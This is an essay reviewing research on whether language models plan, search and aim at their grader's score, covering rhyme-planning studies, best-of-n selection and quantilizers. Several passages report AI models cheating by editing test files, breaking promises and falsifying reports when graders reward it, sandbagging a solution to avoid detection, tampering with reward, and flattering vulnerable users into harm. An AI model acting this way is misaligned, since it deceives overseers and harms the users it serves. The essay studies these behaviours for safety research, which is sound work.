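The best-known evidence that language models plan comes from verse. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, the model wrote a second line that ended in "starving rabbit". At the start of that second line, the researchers found an active feature, a pattern of activations with a recognizable meaning, for words that rhyme with "it". A model that improvised one word at a time would look for a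 rhyme only at the end of the line.

TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that when the researchers then suppressed the rhyme feature, the model ended the line with "jaguar". When they suppressed only "rabbit", it ended the line with "habit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) bases a definition of planning on this case. The model must represent a future word early on, and that representation must influence every word leading up to it.

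Later studies found that models differ. *What's the plan?* (2026) compared two open models of similar size. Gemma2 9B has a feature for words that rhyme with "night", which is active on the last word of the first line and again at the line break. Steering at either position can change the rhyme. Llama 3.1 8B has a similar feature, but it doesn't carry the rhyme over to the line break, and steering there doesn't change the rhyme.

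Model size also matters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that steering could change the rhyme in the larger Qwen-3 models it tested, which have 8 to 14 billion parameters. The steering also changed the words in the middle of the line, but a steered model was just as likely to reach the new rhyme after the original words as after the changed ones. So these models choose a rhyme early but don't choose earlier words that make it easier to reach. They are much smaller than today's leading assistants, which may plan more.

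"Rabbit" and "habit" were both available to Claude, but that doesn't show it compared them, because any model that assigns probabilities to words has a second choice, which takes over if someone removes the first. To show that the model compared two possible lines by a score, researchers would have to find its estimate of how good each line would be, change one estimate and see the choice change. The rhyme interventions establish only that some models represent a future word and use it, which is compatible with all three views. They also concern a single line. To show that an assistant had planned a whole reply to the distressed user, such as by deciding at the outset to comfort first and then advise, the same kind of intervention would have to change what it writes several sentences later.

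### Searching in writing

An assistant that reasons in writing before it answers may run its network thousands of times, and each pass can use the text that earlier passes produced. Millidge distinguished between an optimizer that forms within one pass and one that forms across several. The second kind could hide its working in the wording of ordinary text, though he thought training on text alone would probably not produce this. An optimizer with a scratch-pad would not need to hide its working, because the scratch-pad is meant to carry information forward.

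In theory, this is enough for real search. *Transformers in the Dark* (2026) gives explicit weights for a transformer that reads the record of a search so far and picks the next state with exactly the same probabilities as a given search algorithm. Longer searches need a wider network but not more layers. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that explores a tree depth-first, following one branch to its end before it tries another. One part of its network suppresses branches it has already tried, and another makes it turn back at dead ends. Once it has tried every branch below a point, moving back up becomes the most probable action. This mechanism needs a memory and a way to recognize the goal, but no score to maximize.

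These results concern idealized networks and artificial trees. In real language models, written reasoning was at first a poor form of search. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* cites a 2023 study by Saparov and He, which found that models were "greedy reasoners" that struggled when a proof branched. Reinforcement learning has since produced models that go back over their own work. Bush and colleagues compare how their Sokoban network revises its plans with how DeepSeek-R1, a language model, corrects its own mistakes in its written reasoning. Sandmann and colleagues draw a similar comparison between Leela and language models. In their comparison, the language model guides a search through possible chains of reasoning, and training then reinforces the successful chains.

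If an assistant drafts a reply, judges it and writes another, whether it maximizes or satisfices depends on what makes it stop. The invented figures for the distressed user can illustrate how training might shape this. Suppose the assistant produces each kind of draft as often as the reference policy would, judges drafts correctly by the training score, and keeps the best one so far. Suppose each extra draft also lowers the reward by 0.01, because the developers want to discourage long reasoning. The table shows how much one more draft would raise the score on average.

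| Best draft so far | Expected gain, uncapped score | Expected gain, score capped at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Brush-off | 0.372 | 0.28 |
| Plain help | 0.022 | 0 |
| Very attentive help | 0.002 | 0 |
| Flattery that breeds dependence | 0 | 0 |

With the uncapped score, another draft is worth writing after a brush-off or plain help, but not after very attentive help. The highest-reward policy therefore keeps writing until it has very attentive help or flattery, and ends with flattery one time in twenty. With the cap, it stops at anything better than a brush-off and ends with flattery one time in seventy. Both policies take the first draft that is good enough, just as Simon's calculating seller took the first offer above a price he had worked out. So an assistant that writes "this will do" and stops may have been trained without a cap. The level at which it stops is better evidence of whether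 there was a cap, but only for someone who knows the penalty for writing another draft.

The assistant may also stop for reasons unrelated to quality. Training adjusts the probability of ending the reasoning just as it does for any other output, so a model could have learned to stop after about three paragraphs.

Written reasoning also doesn't necessarily determine what a model does. In the tower-building test, Gemini 1.5 Pro didn't follow its own advice. But text is easier to edit than activations, so a researcher could take reasoning that ranks draft B above draft A, reverse the verdict, and let the model continue. If the model then sends A, the comparison has a causal role at run time, whereas if it still sends B, the verdict had no effect.

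Drafting, judging and revising may themselves be learned habits that the network carries out without search, as a defender of the training-only view could reply. But a chess engine also consists of steps that individually involve no search, and together they compare moves and pick one. If the assistant's verdicts on its drafts actually determine its reply, then it searches at run time even though each pass is amortized, and the training-only view is wrong about that assistant, at least when it reasons this way.

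### The user's next message

Developers ought to worry most about a search that extends to what happens after the reply. An assistant could predict how the distressed user would react to each possible reply and choose the one most likely to bring the user back the next day. It might then choose flattery, or something more effective at bringing the user back, even if training had never reinforced it.

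None of the experiments above tests for this. The poems concern the model's own next words, and Sokoban has no opponent. Chess comes closest, because the opponent responds, but the evidence about the opponent's moves is the weakest part of the Leela results. Jenner and colleagues found that the square of the opponent's reply had no unusual influence on the network's choice. They suggest the reply may be too obvious in most of these puzzles. Cruz found no type of puzzle in which an opponent's move to a square of its own played a significant direct role, though his probes could read such moves from the activations.

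To run a comparable experiment on an assistant, researchers would have to find a representation of the user's next message while the assistant is still composing its reply. They would then change the predicted message, for example from grateful to angry, and check whether the reply changes. If it did, that would show that the assistant uses a prediction about the user. To show that the assistant compares replies, they would need to find separate predictions for two possible replies and reverse its choice by altering one of them. To tell a maximizer from a satisficer, they would have to keep improving the predicted reaction to one reply well after it was already good, and see whether the assistant kept moving towards that reply. For assistants that reason in writing, researchers could begin with conversations in which the assistant writes down such predictions.

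## Does the trained policy aim at the score?

Whether a trained assistant compares replies is a separate question from whether it aims at a high score. It may search for something else, or do whatever it expects its grader to reward without searching at all. We can test whether it aims at the score by checking whether its behaviour depends on what it believes about the grader. If the assistant flatters the distressed user because it expects flattery to score well, it should stop once it learns that flattery now scores badly. Learning this should make no difference if the flattery is only a habit.

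Watching the assistant work can't show whether it aims at the score, because a model that follows the grader and a model that follows the developers act alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, therefore change the model's beliefs about what the grader favours and observe whether its behaviour changes. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it internally represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader favours. They count anything that assesses the model as a grader, including a test's scoring program or a monitor that watches the model after release.

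### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The easiest way to change a model's belief is to state the new one in the prompt, but the beliefs in this experiment are false and often implausible, so the model might not accept them. It might also recognize a test. When the researchers tried this with GPT-5.5, it treated a conflict between a grader and a user as a test in at least one case, and wrote its code the way the user wanted. They therefore implant the beliefs by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further:

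1. They pick a choice that has no right answer, such as whether to build a list in Python with a for-loop or with a more compact construction called a list comprehension.
2. They describe an imaginary world in which OpenAI's grader prefers comprehensions and another authority, such as the users, prefers loops. A language model expands the description into about 9,200 documents, including blog posts, memos and academic papers.
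3. They fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents from the opposite world, in which the grader prefers loops and the users prefer comprehensions.
4. They give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often each one uses comprehensions.

The documents describe what each authority prefers but never show an AI acting on those preferences, because the model could then simply imitate that AI.

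If f is the feature, ¬f its opposite, G the grader and D the other authority, the result is the gap

R(G<sub>f</sub>, D<sub>¬f</sub>) − R(G<sub>¬f</sub>, D<sub>f</sub>)

where R is the share of solutions that have the feature. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The researchers added the second authority because of a problem in early trials. A model that learns that graders like comprehensions may conclude that users like them too, and use them to please the users. In a stranger case, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership must endorse European law, and switched to comprehensions. When the two authorities want opposite things, the model can't please both.

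To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method correctly identified which authority each version had learned to please on short Python tasks and in most other cases, but on three of four sets of tasks the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers suspect that its training was too weak to overcome the original model's tendency to favour graders.

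### What the late checkpoint did with its promise

The main results come from a training run of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers took four checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different stages, and made 36 fine-tuned models from each, covering every pair of authorities and three features of coding style. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. When the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and leadership, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little. This makes it unlikely that the later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents, since that should have widened every gap.

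Because coding style is harmless, another experiment tested honesty. The model has to write a program, but it can get the access it needs only by promising a supervisor never to use an editing tool that the task requires. One copy of each checkpoint read that the grader rewards finishing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other copy read the reverse.

The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The early checkpoint did so 40% and 24% of the time. The change in belief therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 for the late checkpoint and about 2 for the early one. Results were similar on a second task, in which the model is under pressure to falsify a report to a regulator.

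The 87% is close to how often the late checkpoint broke the promise before it read any documents. So the model's behavior changed little when it came to believe that the grader wants finished tasks, but almost completely when it came to believe that the grader wants honesty. The copy that believed the grader wants honesty also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished at any cost, and it still kept its promise. This looks much more like a model that follows its grader than one with a settled attitude to promises.

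Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. When the models chose between loops and comprehensions, the average gap in favour of the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 after it in gpt-oss-120b. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, it rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood had independently formed the impression that Kimi K2.5 learned to seek reward more slowly.

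Training seems to have taught gpt-oss-120b something more general about satisfying graders than a habit of editing test files. Such a habit wouldn't explain why the model's behavior depends on whether its grader likes comprehensions, and the documents never mentioned the cheating. This is a problem for the training-only view, which treats the score as something that shapes the policy from outside. At least some policies represent the grader and act on that representation, although none of these results shows a policy tampering with the reward signal, which is what Turner's prediction is about.

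### How far the result reaches

The o3 checkpoints come from a single run and never had the safety training an assistant gets before release. The tasks were mostly short programming exercises, and on two of the four sets shared with the other models, the trend during training was weak or mixed. A null result would be hard to interpret, because the researchers had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked reliably, and even then models didn't always recall the implanted belief when it was relevant. Fine-tuning may also change a model in unintended ways.

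The method doesn't distinguish a fitness-seeker, which wants approval for its own sake, from a schemer, which wants approval as a means to something else. Both would change their behaviour when their beliefs about the grader changed, and they would behave differently from each other only when the grader no longer had any power over them.

The gap also doesn't show how much reward a model aims for. A solution either uses comprehensions or doesn't, so a policy aiming for the highest possible score and one aiming only for a passing score could produce the same result. A variant of the method could distinguish them. One copy of the model would read that the grader gives full marks to anything above 0.6, and the other that marks keep rising with quality. A policy that maximizes its score should work harder in the second case. A policy that satisfices on the score should stop at about the same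 point in both, if 0.6 is enough for it. A policy that ignores its grader would also do this, so the experiment would only be informative for a model already known to follow a grader.

It is also uncertain whether any of this applies to conversation. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a certain kind of situation. For example, a model may rely on habits of satisfying the user in ordinary chat but reason explicitly about graders in agentic tasks, where it works with tools over many steps as it did in training. They also mention the opposite possibility, that a model trained on human ratings of its replies may be most aware of reward during conversation. The same assistant could therefore flatter a distressed user out of habit but calculate what its tests reward when it writes code.

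### Signs of the grader inside and outside the reasoning

Models without implanted beliefs sometimes reason about graders too. In tests designed to bring this out, the o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of cases and ended with an action aimed at it in 39% to 42%. In one test, the user asks for an odd number, but data attached to the request shows that the grader rewards even ones. In a transcript the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint disregards the user's request in order to satisfy the grader. Some checkpoints also looked for the grading program and read it.

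Anthropic has reported similar signs in the system cards for its models. By Højmark and colleagues' account, early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adapted their output to it. Claude Mythos Preview once obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Judging by its own reasoning, the model accepted a lower score to avoid being caught, although someone who saw only the score might have called this satisficing.

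In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor that reads activations found signs that Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. Anthropic's probes of a later model, Claude Fable 5, showed that it represented environments that were easy to cheat in differently from those that were hard to cheat in. When the researchers steered the activations away from the representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward in training fell. This is causal evidence, like that from the rhyme and chess experiments on planning, and it suggests that the model was using what it represented about the grader to earn reward.

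A model might satisfy a grader without trying to take control of it. Anthropic tested for such attempts in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), the reward-tampering experiment that Turner counts in favour of his view. The researchers led Claude through a series of environments that began with telling users what they wanted to hear and ended with a chance to rewrite its own reward function. By Turner's count, the model rewrote it in 8 of 33,000 trials. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) also stress that tampering was very rare even though Anthropic had carefully designed the series to encourage it.

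A policy that aimed at reward above all else, and recognized its opportunity, should have taken it far more often. But the models of 2024 were much less capable than today's and may not have recognized the opportunity. Redwood's models did learn to edit the tests that decided their reward, which is arguably a mild form of tampering. But training had rewarded exactly that action many times, so the editing by itself could be a habit.

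### Habits that stay with a kind of situation

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, asked whether a model's trained character prevents it from learning to cheat. They trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution of five rules, one of which forbids gaming an evaluation. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks that rewarded cheating, and it learned to cheat anyway. The rule did little to prevent cheating on unfamiliar programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that only a cheat could pass.

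The constitution's effect survived better on simple written tasks in which the prompt reveals how the answer will be scored, such as a thank-you note whose score depends on the number of phrases like "grateful". After the same training in cheating, the models with a constitution exploited such scoring about half as often as gpt-oss-20b did. The researchers also tried adding conversational questions about the constitution to the training and rewarding answers that followed it. Some of these questions were about not gaming a metric, but the models still cheated just as much on programming tasks.

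Khursheed and colleagues did not change the models' beliefs about a grader, so their results can't show whether the cheating depended on such beliefs. The results do suggest that a policy can pursue a score in one kind of task and largely ignore an equally obvious score in another. This is compatible with the results from gpt-oss-120b, because its sensitivity to graders was found in programming tasks, like the ones on which it had learned to cheat.

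A different experiment shows more precisely what a policy learns from its grader. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) trained small language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know." An answer scored 1 if a judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" scored 0.5. The judge, another language model, estimated the probability that an answer was correct and accepted it if the estimate was above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the judge accepted many wrong answers and the trained models answered nearly everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers, which for one judge meant a threshold of about 0.98.

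This judge gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 as the capital of the Roman Republic, so it rejected the answer. On the 750 training questions, Llama-3.1-8B correctly named twelve capitals of states that no longer exist, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, on questions not used in training, the model refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had named correctly before. With "I don't know" blocked, it still gave the right answer for 94% of the capitals it had refused to name.

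The model had clearly not learned the number 0.98, or even the judge's verdicts. Across four judges, it declined to name between 62% and 95% of the former capitals that its own judge would have accepted, and each refusal would earn 0.5 instead of 1. It also still named most of the capitals of present-day states that the judge would have rejected, which would earn 0 instead of the 0.5 for "I don't know". A policy that predicted the judge's verdict on each answer and acted on the prediction would have scored higher in both cases. The judge rejected former capitals more often than present-day ones, and the model had turned this difference in degree into a rule to decline the first kind of question and answer the second.

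Grading errors without a pattern barely spread to new questions. One artificial grader rewarded wrong answers according to an arbitrary formula that accepted 35% of all possible wrong answers. It accepted 83% to 85% of the wrong answers that models trained with it gave on the training questions, but only 35% to 36% of those they gave on new questions, which is what chance would produce. The models had memorized which wrong answers were rewarded in training.

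The results don't require Llama to have acted on a crude belief that its judge never accepts former capitals, because making "I don't know" more likely on a dozen similar questions would have the same effect. The models also had to answer in a few words without reasoning, which left them little opportunity to think about a judge. For small models that answer directly, though, this is good evidence that training with a threshold in the grader can produce a rule about topics without producing an aim to reach the threshold.

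The same thing could happen with the distressed user. The assistant may learn little that carries over if a grader overrates flattery in a few unrelated conversations, but if the grader does so whenever the user is lonely, the assistant may learn to flatter lonely people, even some for whom plain help would have scored higher.

### Learning whom to flatter

Williams and colleagues produced something very close to this. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small assistant that already had safety training, and had it talk to users played by another language model, which rated its replies from 1 to 10. In the therapy-like conversations, the user described a temptation, such as drinking or gambling. Each round of training used the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as examples of what to do and the lowest-rated sixteenth as examples of what to avoid, imitating the thumbs-up and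 thumbs-down buttons of a real product. The researchers repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

When every simulated user rewarded encouragement, the assistant learned within a few rounds to encourage drug use, theft and violence. The researchers then made the experiment more realistic by dividing the users into two groups. Vulnerable users rewarded the assistant for endorsing their temptations, while the others rewarded good advice. Notes about each user, similar to an assistant's memory of earlier chats, described the vulnerable ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

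Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the assistant learned to identify them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. In one pair of examples that differed only in the user's character traits, it gave one user a harmful reply and the other a sensible one. It could do this without the notes calling anyone gullible. The change was hard to detect, since the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

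Similar problems appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Adding safety data helped little in the therapy conversations, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful often helped. But when the task was to book tickets with a broken tool, the assistant trained on filtered data learned to talk users out of booking, instead of learning to lie that the booking had succeeded. The training algorithm produced this new behaviour, so the policy need not have been looking for another way to win approval.

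A cap on the score would remove the reason to flatter vulnerable users only if plain help reached the cap with those users, who mark honest advice down. Suppose, with invented figures, that vulnerable users rate flattery 0.95 and plain help 0.4, while other users rate flattery 0.3 and plain help 0.7. If 2% of users are vulnerable, plain help for everyone gets an average score of 0.694. Flattering only the vulnerable users raises the average to 0.705, a difference that few developers would notice. With scores capped at 0.6, the averages become 0.596 and 0.6, so flattering the vulnerable users still gets a higher score.

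### Approval or habit

The results with simulated users show that training can produce very selective behaviour. A policy that behaves this way might predict what each user will approve of and do that, or it might have learned to encourage users whose notes contain certain cues and to advise everyone else sensibly. Both policies would treat the two groups differently and earn the same ratings in training, so the selectivity is no evidence that the policy pursues approval. Llama's refusal to name former capitals was also selective, and that policy served its judge poorly.

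Other findings from the study are just as ambiguous. The harmful behaviour spread to temptations that were not in a model's training, and often to other kinds of conversation. Either a policy aimed at approval or a broad habit of indulging people could explain this. When the researchers let a trained model reason in private before replying, it often showed a willingness to manipulate the user, but it nearly always claimed to be acting for the user's own good and rarely gave openly harmful reasons.

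Williams and colleagues don't trust this reasoning, which would otherwise count against the idea that the model was seeking approval. They describe it as motivated reasoning, which justifies what training has already inclined the model to do. Micah Carroll, one of the study's two lead authors, returned to the subject in 2025 with Niki Howe. According to Khursheed and colleagues' summary of that work, models showed motivated reasoning when the researchers trained them towards a behaviour and then gave them a constitution that forbade it.

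Khursheed and colleagues found the same effect when the constitution was part of the model's own training. They rewarded models for answering harmful requests written as mathematics problems. The models with a constitution preceded 92% of their harmful answers with an argument that their rules didn't apply, for example because a homemade blade is only a small weapon. The model without a constitution did this for 34% of its harmful answers. Both kinds of model ended up giving harmful answers about equally often, so the arguments seem to reflect the rules that conflict with an answer more than the cause of the model's behaviour.

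A better test would separate the cue from the approval. In training, dependent users always rewarded encouragement and independent users always rewarded good advice. Researchers could add users who break this pattern and make the policy aware of what they like, without any further training:

| User | What the user rewards | A policy with a learned habit | A policy that pursues approval |
|---|---|---|---|
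| Dependent | Encouragement | Encourages | Encourages |
| Independent | Good advice | Advises | Advises |
| Dependent | Good advice | Encourages | Advises |
| Independent | Encouragement | Advises | Encourages |

The policies differ only in the last two rows. The simplest version would put the user's preference in the notes, such as that this user gives a thumbs-down to anyone who makes excuses for him. A capable model might recognize such a note as a test. Researchers could then implant the belief with documents instead, as in the o3 experiments, teaching one copy of the model that dependent people reward encouragement and the other that they reward frankness.

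Even then, an assistant that switches to frankness might be doing what it thinks the user wants. The test therefore also needs a conflict between approval and the user's wishes. For example, the notes could record that a user has asked for honest advice about drinking but consistently rates replies that excuse it higher. A policy that pursues approval would excuse the drinking, and one that respects the user's request would not. A policy acting from habit would follow whichever cues it had learned.

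Researchers should run the same conversations on the reference model, because it may already have some tendency to please. The comparison should test whether training on ratings has made the policy more sensitive to what a user will approve of, or has only changed how it treats people who resemble the users in its training. In the second case, changing the policy's beliefs about ratings would have little effect, and the developers would have to retrain it on conversations with such people.

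## Choosing among sampled replies

A policy that takes no account of its grader can still be part of a system that maximizes the grader's score. In best-of-n sampling, developers sample n replies, score each one and send the user the highest-scoring one. A few lines of code outside the model compare the scores, as they did for the chess player that scored every legal move. The method needs no further training, but it takes about n times as much compute as sampling once.

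### How far best-of-n can move a policy

The selector can only return a reply that it has drawn. If the policy gives a reply y with probability π(y), the chance that y turns up at least once in n draws is at most n · π(y). Best-of-n therefore can't make any reply more than n times as likely as it was. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, derive the exact probability:

π<sub>n</sub>(y) = π(y) · p<sub>≤</sub>(y)<sup>n−1</sup> · Σ<sub>i=1…n</sub> (p<sub><</sub>(y) / p<sub>≤</sub>(y))<sup>i−1</sup>

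Here p<sub><</sub>(y) is the probability that another draw scores lower than y, and p<sub>≤</sub>(y) is the probability that it scores no higher. The middle factor almost eliminates low-scoring replies. The sum lies between 1 and n, and is close to n for a high-scoring reply that the policy rarely gives. At n = 16, a rare reply in the middle of the ranking becomes about 2,000 times less likely, while a rare reply at the very top becomes almost 16 times more likely. Flattery in the example of the distressed user is a rare reply at the top, the kind that brings best-of-n closest to its limit.

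Two other properties are easier to derive from ranks than from scores. Let u be the share of the policy's replies that score lower than a given reply. If no two replies tie, the rank of a single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws ranks below u only if all n draws do, which has probability u<sup>n</sup>. The winner's rank therefore has density n · u<sup>n−1</sup>, and its average is

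∫ u · n · u<sup>n−1</sup> du = n / (n + 1)

with the integral running from 0 to 1. One draw has an average rank of 50%, the best of four has 80%, and the best of sixteen has 94%.

The KL divergence comes from the same density. Under it, log u averages −1/n, so

∫ n · u<sup>n−1</sup> · log(n · u<sup>n−1</sup>) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and 3.17 nats at n = 64. These are upper limits, because the divergence is smaller when the same reply can be drawn more than once, as often happens if only four replies are possible.

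### Sixteen draws for the distressed user

Suppose the developers train the assistant on the capped reward, and the resulting policy flatters distressed users 1.4% of the time. They then deploy it with a selector that ranks n sampled replies by the uncapped score. The selector returns flattery whenever at least one of the n replies is flattery, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0142)<sup>n</sup>.

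| Replies drawn | Flattery returned | Average proxy score | Average true benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 5.6% | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 20% | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| 64 | 60% | 0.89 | 0.38 |

A few draws help the user, because very attentive help is often chosen over plain help. Four draws work best here. With more, the proxy score keeps rising, but flattery is chosen too often and the true benefit falls. At sixteen draws, flattery is 14 times as likely as under the trained policy, even though the weights still come from training with the capped reward.

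The developers could avoid this by giving the selector the capped score too. Plain help, very attentive help and flattery would then tie at 0.6, and a selector that broke ties at random would return flattery 1.4% of the time however many replies it drew. The cap works because it creates these ties. Taking the logarithm of the score or squeezing it into a narrower range would leave every choice the same because, as Sessa and colleagues point out, best-of-n depends only on how replies rank.

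### Taking the first acceptable reply

The selector can also draw replies one at a time and return the first that scores at least 0.6, instead of drawing a fixed number. In the example, this first-acceptable sampling removes the remaining brush-offs and leaves flattery at 1.4%. It needs a second draw in fewer than 1% of conversations.

Here the deployed system satisfices in Simon's sense at run time. The policy that generates the replies does not need to contain an aspiration level or a search, just as the buyers who made offers on the house did not need to know the seller's price.

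If a share q of the policy's replies pass the threshold, first-acceptable sampling multiplies the probability of each passing reply by 1/q and reduces the rest to zero. Jessica Taylor had already studied this rule for agents in general at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her "quantilizer" with the problem of an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not this causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions people ordinarily take. It ranks the actions by its utility function and picks one at random from the top share q, in proportion to the base probabilities.

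A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the base distribution. So if ordinary traders cause some average amount of harm that the utility function leaves out, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes at most ten times that amount on average. A maximizer has no such limit, since it may choose an action that people would almost never take. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* explains Taylor's further result that quantilizing achieves the highest expected utility of any method that never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely.

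In the example, only very attentive help and flattery pass a threshold of 0.75, and together they make up 28% of the trained policy's replies. First-acceptable sampling makes each of them 3.5 times as likely, so flattery makes up 5% of its replies, and its average proxy score is 0.81. Best-of-4 makes flattery 3.9 times as likely and has an average proxy score of 0.78. The satisficing selector therefore scores higher than the maximizing one while amplifying flattery less. Its average true benefit is also higher, at 0.77.

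The comparison can go the other way when measured by KL divergence. Picking at random from the top sixteenth of replies gives a divergence of log 16, or 2.77 nats, from the original policy, compared with 1.84 for best-of-16. Both methods make a reply at most sixteen times as likely, but best-of-16 has the lower divergence because it sometimes returns replies from lower in the ranking. The sixteenfold limit is more useful than KL divergence for a rare and very harmful reply, because it applies to every reply individually, while KL divergence is an average.

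A quantilizer fixes q, so the score needed to pass varies from one conversation to the next, while first-acceptable sampling fixes that score and lets q vary. If the developers set the threshold at 0.9, only flattery would pass, and the selector would keep drawing until it found some, which would take about seventy draws on average. The same could happen with a threshold of 0.6 in a conversation where good advice scores 0.4, as it might with the vulnerable users in Williams and colleagues' simulations, who rewarded encouragement instead.

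Limiting the number of draws protects against this. If the selector stops after at most sixteen draws and returns the last one, no reply can become more than sixteen times as likely as in a single draw. Simon's decision-maker also changed approach after an unsuccessful search, but by lowering the aspiration level.

Selection also fails when the policy almost never produces an acceptable reply. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, found this with reasoning models given prompts designed to get around their safety training. Even the safest of twenty candidates for the next reasoning step stayed below the safety threshold. Inserting "Wait, think safely" whenever a step fell below the threshold did work, and cut the success rate of one set of attacks on one model from 63% to 6%. Ghosal and colleagues call this method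 satisficing, but the inserted words change what the model is likely to write, which a selector can't do.

### Overoptimization with frozen weights

The rise and fall of true benefit in the example is a case of overoptimization, which means raising a proxy score past the point where the thing it stands for begins to decline. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on this "gold" model's comparisons of pairs of replies. They then optimized language models from the GPT-3 series against the proxies and tracked how the gold model scored the resulting replies.

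The gold score first rose and then fell under both methods. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and the initial gold score set to zero, these formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

The coefficient α describes the early gains and β the damage from overoptimization, and both can differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e<sup>α/β − 1</sup>. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 samples, and it then accurately predicted the gold score with up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats of KL divergence. Larger proxy models and more training data both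 reduced overoptimization.

Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. Policy changes unrelated to the score still add to the divergence, and a small change in the right place can alter behaviour a great deal. The same KL divergence therefore does not represent the same amount of optimization in the two methods. The methods looked more alike when the researchers compared them at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak gold score.

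In the best-of-n experiments, the policy's weights stayed the same, so all of the optimization pressure came from the selector. The decline in quality can't have come from the policy learning to pursue the proxy score, or from any habit that the score had reinforced. Judging an assistant's tendency to overoptimize by its weights alone will miss the effect of the selector.

These experiments are four years old and used only one kind of task. They also treated the gold model's scores as correct by definition, whereas human ratings can differ from what people actually want. Gao and colleagues expected their formulas might fail for models able to manipulate the proxy, but the models they tested were too weak to do this.

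### When more draws do harm

More recent work explains when the decline should occur. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe the true quality of replies as a function r(u) of their rank on the proxy score. The average true quality under best-of-n is then

f(n) = ∫ r(u) · n · u<sup>n−1</sup> du

As n grows, the weight in this average moves towards u = 1, the top of the proxy's ranking. If true quality is falling as rank approaches the very top, enough draws will make the average fall too, however good the proxy is elsewhere. If true quality rises with rank up to a single turning point and falls after it, the average has at most one peak. That peak can lie below n = 1, in which case any selection lowers the average. A proxy that is misleading in the middle of the ranking but not at the top can instead lower the average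 at first and raise it later.

Khalaf and colleagues state the single-peak theorem for any bounded measure of true quality, which is too broad. Suppose the only good replies are those the proxy ranks between the 40th and 60th percentiles or between the 99.8th and 99.95th. The chance of getting a good reply is then about 20% with one draw, 2% with ten, 47% with a thousand and less than 1% with ten thousand. A developer who tested this system with up to ten draws could not tell from the results how well a thousand would work. The theorem does hold for a proxy that goes wrong only among the highest-ranked replies, which is the usual worry.

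Their remedy, HedgeTune, looks for the peak. It requires a sample of replies with both proxy and true scores, and finds the n at which one more draw would neither help nor harm:

∫ r(u) · (1 + n · log u) · u<sup>n−1</sup> du = 0

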